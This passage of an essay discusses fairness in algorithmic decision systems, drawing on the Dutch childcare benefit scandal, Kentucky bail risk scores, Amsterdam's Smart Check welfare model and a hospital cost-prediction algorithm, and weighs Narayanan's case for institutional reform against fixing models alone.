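People may also need protections unrelated to group averages. A Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over this in 2021. Equal rates of false accusation across groups would still have left innocent families in debt. Narayanan argues that such cases call for explanations and a real chance to appeal, which organisations resist because they require staff.

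A fair score can also lead to unequal results once people act on it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants overall, although the two groups benefited about equally within each county. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere, a difference that adjusting the scores' error rates would not have revealed.

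Narayanan would prefer researchers to study the whole organisation, including whether the money for a model would do more good elsewhere. A member of Amsterdam's council raised the same question about Smart Check, suggesting that the city could have hired more people to talk to residents. Narayanan admits that fixing the model has sometimes worked, as when Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, and that it is hard to test whether small fixes delay larger reforms.

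When Amsterdam dropped its Smart Check model, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told journalists that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, although the city did not treat it as one. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, when nobody had tried to correct the officials' bias systematically. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

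The reply is strong against anyone who thinks that rejecting a model removes the unfairness. It is weaker against Narayanan, who wants to reform the institution as well and accepts fairness statistics as a way to diagnose problems. Such statistics helped diagnose bias among Amsterdam's caseworkers, which the city measured only because it was building a model to replace them.

The hospital algorithm that predicted costs is a better counterexample. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and changing the outcome it predicted removed most of that difference without any wider reform of American health care. But the researchers found this correction by questioning the programme's purpose, and equalising error rates in predicted cost would not have led them to it.
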